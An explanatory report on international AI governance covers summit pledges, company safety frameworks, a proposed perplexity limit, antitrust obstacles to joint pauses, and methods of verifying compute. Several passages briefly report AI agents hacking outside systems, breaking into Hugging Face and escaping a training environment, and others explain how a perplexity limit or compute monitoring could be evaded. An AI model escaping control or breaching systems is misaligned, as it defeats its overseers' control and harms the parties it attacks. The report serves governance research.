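Companies made more demanding commitments at the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. No other summit has come so close to limiting the race, but each company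 set its own threshold and decided for itself whether it had reached it.

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The "action" in its name meant the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president announced a €200 billion fund. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes companies presenting their safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, outside the official summit.

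Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). On the promises companies had made at earlier summits, the signatories wrote only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain objected that the text did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025), whereas Vance had used his speech to attack excessive regulation.

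Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted the Paris summit to turn the earlier promises into requirements to test models before release and share the results, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. A summit cannot impose such requirements, but the governments there could have promised to legislate.

By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, investment and access had largely replaced safety on the agenda. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani announced AI investments of about $110 billion and $100 billion. Companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The United States signed this summit's declaration, probably because it did not restrict frontier development.

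### The safety report and the testing institutes

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries nominated expert advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

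The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit. According to RUSI, the summit's organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room. Governments had funded the report and helped choose its experts, but this did not make them discuss its findings. Bengio's newer UN panel could also struggle to get governments to discuss its work.

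Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and other governments followed. An international network was launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The British institute, the American institute and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. They are now the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

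The testing has continued. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the American centre evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump had postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported.

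Competition weakened even a voluntary review before it began. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether companies are cooperating. The review process was confidential, so in September a group of policy advocates urged Trump to publish its framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### How companies score

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess than most because they had a deadline. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had published theirs between 3 and 10 February. It is very unlikely that four companies chose the same week by chance, so the promise almost certainly affected when they published, and perhaps whether they did.

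It had less influence on what they wrote. xAI published a draft that covered only models not yet in development. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. The standard was stricter than anything in the industry, but most companies also fell well short of what others had shown to be possible.

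Seven American companies had made an earlier set of eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, on matters such as outside testing, security and research into risks. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

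A company can protect its weights well without telling anyone how, and may have good reasons for secrecy. The zeros therefore show only that companies did not prove they had kept the promise. High scores do not guarantee safe behaviour either. OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

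The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index asks outside experts to grade companies on a wider range of behaviour. In the December 2025 edition, they assessed eight companies, three of them Chinese, on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, C+. No company got higher than a D for preparing for catastrophic loss of control. The institute is not a neutral judge, because it campaigns against superintelligence, though the experts set the grades. They graded companies against their own idea of good practice, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise.

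None of these studies can show what the companies would have done without their pledges. Almost every leading American developer signed, so there is no similar company to compare them with. DeepSeek did not sign, but it also differs from OpenAI in the laws it operates under, its investors and its access to chips. Companies also help write these commitments and may agree mainly to things they already plan to do. The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 is better evidence than any of the scores that pledges changed behaviour, because little besides the deadline explains the timing.

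### How governments score

Researchers at the University of Toronto have long scored how well members of the G7 and G20 keep the promises they make at summits. For each commitment, a country gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none. They average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent and +1 becomes 100. Across all subjects, the G7 averages roughly 75 per cent and the G20 around 70.

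These figures look better than the companies' scores, but a group whose members all did half of what they promised would still score 50 per cent. Easy promises count as much as hard ones, and a government loses nothing when it stops making a promise. In 2026 the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their summit texts, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, although their ministers had just launched a new version of its reporting framework.

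### What competition did to the promises in 2026

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic made one of the strongest promises in the industry, committing to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, when keeping that promise threatened to put it at a disadvantage, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, citing its competitors' progress.

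In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and each could check on the others. This is how a company should behave in an assurance game, where each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate. But a conditional promise requires no action until others meet the condition, so a company that had no wish to pause could make the same one.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

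OpenAI's behaviour suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic. It paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's leaders as saying that this second pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop alone for a while, but OpenAI did so in response to frightening accidents, and there is no evidence that a pledge made the difference.

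On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
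2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the measures were already in place or had been promised before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". In June he had asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

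The accord has since become more specific. A White House task force met the six companies and then set a deadline for appointing auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December to hire them, and deadlines in January cover standards for the controls and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Seoul deadline worked reasonably well, so the companies will probably appoint the auditors. It is less clear that the auditors can force a change, because the companies hire them and no law requires anyone to act on what they find.

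France tried to gather a wider group. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Alerts could still be useful, because one company's account of an escape may help another company prevent a similar one. But companies that sign commit to disclosing their failures, while Google and Meta can read those disclosures without making their own.

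### A limit based on how well models predict text

The main promises of 2026 concern how carefully companies work, but in late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

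Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers show the model a passage and record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

If the probabilities for four tokens are ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model is then roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity. They call it pretraining loss because it measures the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

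*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Companies rarely volunteer such information, so publishing it gives the proposal some credibility.

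Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan also explained that loss alone would make a poor limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

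Companies could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it much less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss smaller ones. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If its developer trained it to give 1 per cent of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, its perplexity would rise to about 2.4, and it could be as good as before at everything else.

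Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep looking for better training methods and save them for when the perplexity limit rises. The estimate behind the draft treaty on superintelligence implies that a one-year halt would leave enough unused progress to triple what the same chips could do. A company that broke the agreement could use that progress to get far ahead. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods too. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a competent third party enforced it.

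Constantin points out that OpenAI has not named a first limit, anyone to check it or any consequence for breaking it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers part of what is missing, a plan to give outside evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These figures would show some of the progress that perplexity does not capture, but only at Anthropic unless its competitors did the same.

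### Why companies might need help to make a pact

Even if the companies agreed on a limit, signing it might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause could look like such a deal, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains. The risk depends on how the companies arrange it:

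| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| The companies sign a joint agreement to pause | High |

Written commitments, mutual checks and penalties for defectors would make a pause work, but they would also make it look illegal under antitrust law, because they are evidence of an agreement between competitors. A safety argument might not protect the companies. When engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the whole purpose of antitrust law.

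A court might be more sympathetic about a risk of catastrophe, but a company would need years to find out. If it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused. A friendly administration could not fully protect it, because state governments can bring their own cases. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of such cases may discourage even joint safety tests and information sharing. Companies also have an interest in exaggerating the legal risk, since it gives them a respectable reason not to slow down.

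The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and they could say when courts should weigh the safety benefits of a pause. A law would be a more complete solution, because companies would not need an agreement if Congress required every developer to stop at a certain threshold. Felstead does not expect Congress to act soon, and he opposes a general exemption because companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

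A public body could also do things that companies cannot easily do for one another, such as inspecting training data without passing secrets to a competitor, deciding whether a safeguard is good enough to justify the next step, and applying the same rule to companies that would rather not sign. OpenAI has accepted part of this in principle, writing in *Our principles* that it expects to sometimes need governments and international agencies to make sure that serious safety problems are solved before it goes further.

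An American regulator could do this for the six companies that signed the White House accord, but it would have no authority over DeepSeek or Moonshot in China. Anthropic's condition for a pause is that developers in several countries stop and can verify that the others have stopped.

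## Whether compliance could be checked

Anthropic's condition for a pause and the draft treaty on superintelligence both depend on a way to check compliance. Most plans for checking it focus on compute. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need large buildings and a lot of power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the alternatives are worse because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors would have to search much more intrusively to account for them.

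Inspectors tracking new chips would have few firms to watch besides TSMC. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the four that name a limit put it at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or (in two cases) 10²⁷. Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and that training makes use of 40 per cent of this. The number of chips that would reach the limit in 100 days is then easy to work out:

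1. Each chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 4 × 10¹⁴, useful operations a second.
2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time.
3. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.5 × 10²¹ gives about 29,000 chips.

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $900 million. They would draw about 29 megawatts continuously, since 10,000 H100s need roughly 10 megawatts.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips. This table shows how many it would take to train an equally capable model in 100 days:

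| Years from now | If the compute needed falls to a third each year | If it falls to a sixth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

The middle column uses the rate that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty. The right-hand column uses the central estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which is more recent and compares models' abilities with the compute used to train them. The paper's range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. Other estimates are closer to the middle column. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

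An agreement that stopped training runs from growing might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. But Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that AI systems could take over much of the research and speed it up.

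Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on compute could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification could instead be used to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against them. An agreement that gave governments five years to prepare would be worth having, but its supporters should not promise a permanent ban.

### Four questions for inspectors

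Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking compliance into four questions. Did the developer use its chips as it declared? Did that use comply with the rules? Did the developer use the same chips for anything else? Does it have other chips that it has not declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, its chance of being caught would be about 20 per cent. That would be far too low to deter racing in the prisoner's dilemma example at the start, where a penalty of 2 worked only if detection was more likely than not.

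### Finding the chips

A chip register like the one in the draft treaty would reveal where a country's computing power is, but not its models or algorithms, which are much more sensitive. Inspectors could test the register's accuracy by checking a random sample of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is technically feasible today.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of the remaining owners, but around a million chips could still be unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous training runs of the size above, although the chips are probably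 scattered among many owners.

A chip can also help to prove where it is. In one method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. The options include location signals, inspections and statements from companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's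 Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. But independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contain much of the necessary technology.

The bill is part of negotiations over the annual defence bill, and the final text is due in December 2026. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. A bigger problem for an agreement with China is that the bill covers only chips in foreign countries, so Washington would learn more about chips abroad, but Beijing would learn nothing about those in the United States.

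Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission and without exposing what happens inside. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from a single experiment, in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but none of the four smaller ones. Smaller sites look too much like ordinary commercial buildings, though spy agencies may be able to detect some of them.

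Electricity records can help verifiers find data centres, because a data centre uses a lot of power at a steady rate all day. But verifiers would need power companies to cooperate, and would have to rule out factories and cryptocurrency mines that use power in a similar way. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually. It estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s.

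A 29,000-chip training run is now well above the smallest size that satellites can detect. If the compute needed for such a run fell to a third of its level each year, the run would drop below that size in about a year. If it fell to a sixth, that would take about seven months. These calculations also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state did try, outsiders could not rule out a secret facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. So even now, neither Washington nor Beijing could use satellites to confirm that its rival had no secret run of this size.

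### Inspectors on site

Governments could send inspectors to declared data centres without waiting for new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as "currently deployable", but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors already do similar work, and in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of their methods to see what AI inspectors might learn.

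Inspectors can count chips, compare them with the register and look for signs of tampering. They can also confirm that a data centre is switched off, which makes a complete shutdown easier to verify than a partial limit. However, they cannot tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it. Escorts could keep inspectors away from secrets, as they do at nuclear sites, but this would also limit what inspectors could learn.

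Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and most would combine them with cameras and other equipment. Brundage and others have described a more demanding standard, with short-notice visits, tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, but do not think it is feasible yet.

### Recording what the chips compute

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of technology that could show what chips are doing: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

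A chip with the right security features would run only approved system software and sign a record of the code and data it used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties use their secrets in the same program without showing them to each other. For example, one government could run safety tests on another country's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

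These features would give the most detailed view of what a chip did, but they have a poor security record. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust features that an American company had designed, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

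Separate devices avoid some of these problems because governments can jointly examine them beforehand and add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one for the point where a group of chips connects to the outside world. It would record a fingerprint (a short code that changes if the data changes) of everything that enters or leaves. The fingerprints would reveal almost nothing about the data, which the developer would keep.

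Inspectors could later choose some of the records at random. The developer would supply the data, and the inspectors would check that it matched the fingerprints. They would then repeat part of the work on a secure computer and see whether the results agreed. If 1 per cent of the records were false, checking 500 would give them a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one false record. However, researchers have not yet shown that repeating the work would always expose a false record.

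*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by MIRI, the institute that drafted the superintelligence treaty, proposes protecting the developer's secrets by doing this analysis on computers with no outside connection. The developer could then make sure that little more than a verdict got out.

The fingerprinting device would be fairly cheap to develop. Its designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device could not find undeclared data centres.

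Power meters and other sensors reveal less about a developer's work but are also less precise. If a data centre used enough power for 10²⁶ operations and the developer's declared work accounted for only 6 × 10²⁵, inspectors would want to know what the rest was for. But if their estimates could be wrong by 10 per cent, they could miss 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the level at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training. Meters would therefore be more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

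Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually rely on each of these three technologies, but that a capable state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. A precise system might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for each chip.

### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards and protection for whistleblowers, regular interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Unlike a network device, a whistleblower can reveal a hidden data centre as well as forbidden work at a declared one. Verifiers could protect trade secrets by asking staff only whether their company had broken particular rules.

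These methods already exist, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. If AI took over enough of the work that only 30 people knew, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. A government could also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chance might be much lower in both cases.

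### Prototypes in 2026

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one of the first attempts to build such a system. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on a pilot that combines devices that copy network data with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The paper gives examples of claims that developers might want to prove, such as that their chips are only running existing models, not training new ones.

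Another company, Lucid Computing, is installing equipment on 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the system is supposed to check where the chips are, how people use them and which model is loaded, and to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. The institute will try to defeat the system without showing Lucid its plans in advance, and will publish the results even if they are embarrassing. The project is due to last 18 months.

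Verification systems need to be tested by independent attackers, because a system that works only when everyone cooperates is of little use between rivals. The field lacks these tests most. Lucid reports Amodo's assessment that methods for repeating a developer's work have advanced well, but that work on securing the computers that would do this is behind schedule, and that nobody has begun testing the whole process against determined attackers.

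Lucid says its project will not produce "a treaty-grade verification stack". The training run in the example above would need about 1,800 times as many chips as the system covers, and Lucid says nobody knows how to expand the system to that size. The system also cannot check chips that are not part of it.

There is interest in verification in both the United States and China. On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on how the two governments could develop methods that both trust. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the contributors, has called the story of a race for world dominance largely a fiction. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers should keep tamper-evident records of what their models do and that outsiders should be able to check the records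 without seeing the models.

The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the Scientific Panel on AI, has published a brief on ways to confirm how developers train and test frontier systems, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. A UN body could be a useful place to agree on what developers should have to prove, even if American and Chinese engineers did most of the technical work.

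### What makes checking harder

Developers are getting better at training a model across many smaller sites. This makes satellite images and visits to individual buildings less useful. Whistleblower programmes would still work, and so would a chip register, since the developer would need chips wherever it trained the model.

A limit on training also does not cover much of the computing that makes AI capable, because developers can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more compute each time someone uses it. Devices in a large data centre could monitor this computing too, but a government would first have to decide how much use to allow. It might also be hard to tell use from training, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time doing tasks, as it does when people use it.

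Most of the methods that Baker and colleagues examine are for checking work that takes thousands of chips several months. A dangerous model can run on far fewer chips. If its developer has already released it for download, inspectors cannot find all the copies.

### What inspectors could check now and later

The United States and China could start now by exchanging lists of large data centres, comparing them with satellite images and sales records, and sending inspectors to the declared sites. They could also confirm that particular sites were shut down, interview staff, and begin tracking new chips from the factory. Together, these measures would probably reveal most large violations, but neither government could be confident of finding a well-hidden one.

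With more investment, inspectors might be able to check that a declared data centre had stayed within a training limit, or that a company was using a model that had passed agreed tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of a proposed deal between the two countries, says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. That seems optimistic for a system that must withstand attacks by a major power, since Lucid expects to spend 18 months testing 16 chips. One to two years might be long enough for a first version that governments could use alongside inspectors and spies.

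Plan A aims to give the United States confidence that it has accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million chips to China without naming an owner, and 1.5 per cent of those alone is about 17,000. If the compute needed for the example training run fell by two-thirds each year, 17,000 chips would be more than enough for it within a year.

No proposal yet offers a sure way to find small hidden clusters, detect every dangerous use of a model that people have already downloaded, or stop researchers from discovering more efficient algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think agreements on AI can be verifiable, but they expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Inspectors also can't make up for a badly chosen rule. They might prove that a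 company trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without knowing whether the model was safe.

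## What earlier arms control shows

Governments have made treaties on weapons and other dangerous technologies since the nineteenth century, with mixed results. Inspectors are useful only if governments let them in and act on what they find.

### How often treaties work

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of studies that measured what treaties had achieved. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 studies and combined the results of about 82 that gave enough detail, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary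 for policymakers, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or similar body could impose a specific penalty. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them. If the same is true of AI, the OECD's reporting systems and the UN's Global Dialogue will change little by themselves, and a pact with penalties among a few countries would be more likely to work.

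The review is a rough guide, though. To compare very different studies, it converts each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cut pollution by an estimated 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and another by 2 per cent, with a standard error of half a point. Their Z-statistics are 1.3 and 4, so the second treaty scores higher even though its estimated effect is a tenth of the size. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to know what they would have done without them.

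The researchers left out treaties between only two countries, which include the main agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in force from 1994, let each side inspect the other at short notice, keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock and watch by satellite without interference. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, although the end of the Cold War may have done as much as the treaties. Russia halted inspections under the latest treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could inspect the other's territory to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

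Trade agreements have an advantage over arms control. According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, they rest on an exchange of concessions, whereas in disarmament every state has an interest in every other state's compliance. A country can answer an illegal tariff with its own tariff and suffer only tolerable harm, but a government that answered cheating on an AI agreement by racing again would increase the danger to itself.

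### The Baruch Plan

Less than a year after bombing Hiroshima, the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee's expert advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not stop countries from building bombs. They wanted a UN authority to control the raw materials and run every dangerous activity itself. It would spread its plants across several countries, so no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

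Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, made it much tougher. No country could veto action against a violator, and punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including an atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States had still given up almost nothing. The Soviet Union proposed roughly the reverse. Governments would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it.

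By then both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for reasons including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

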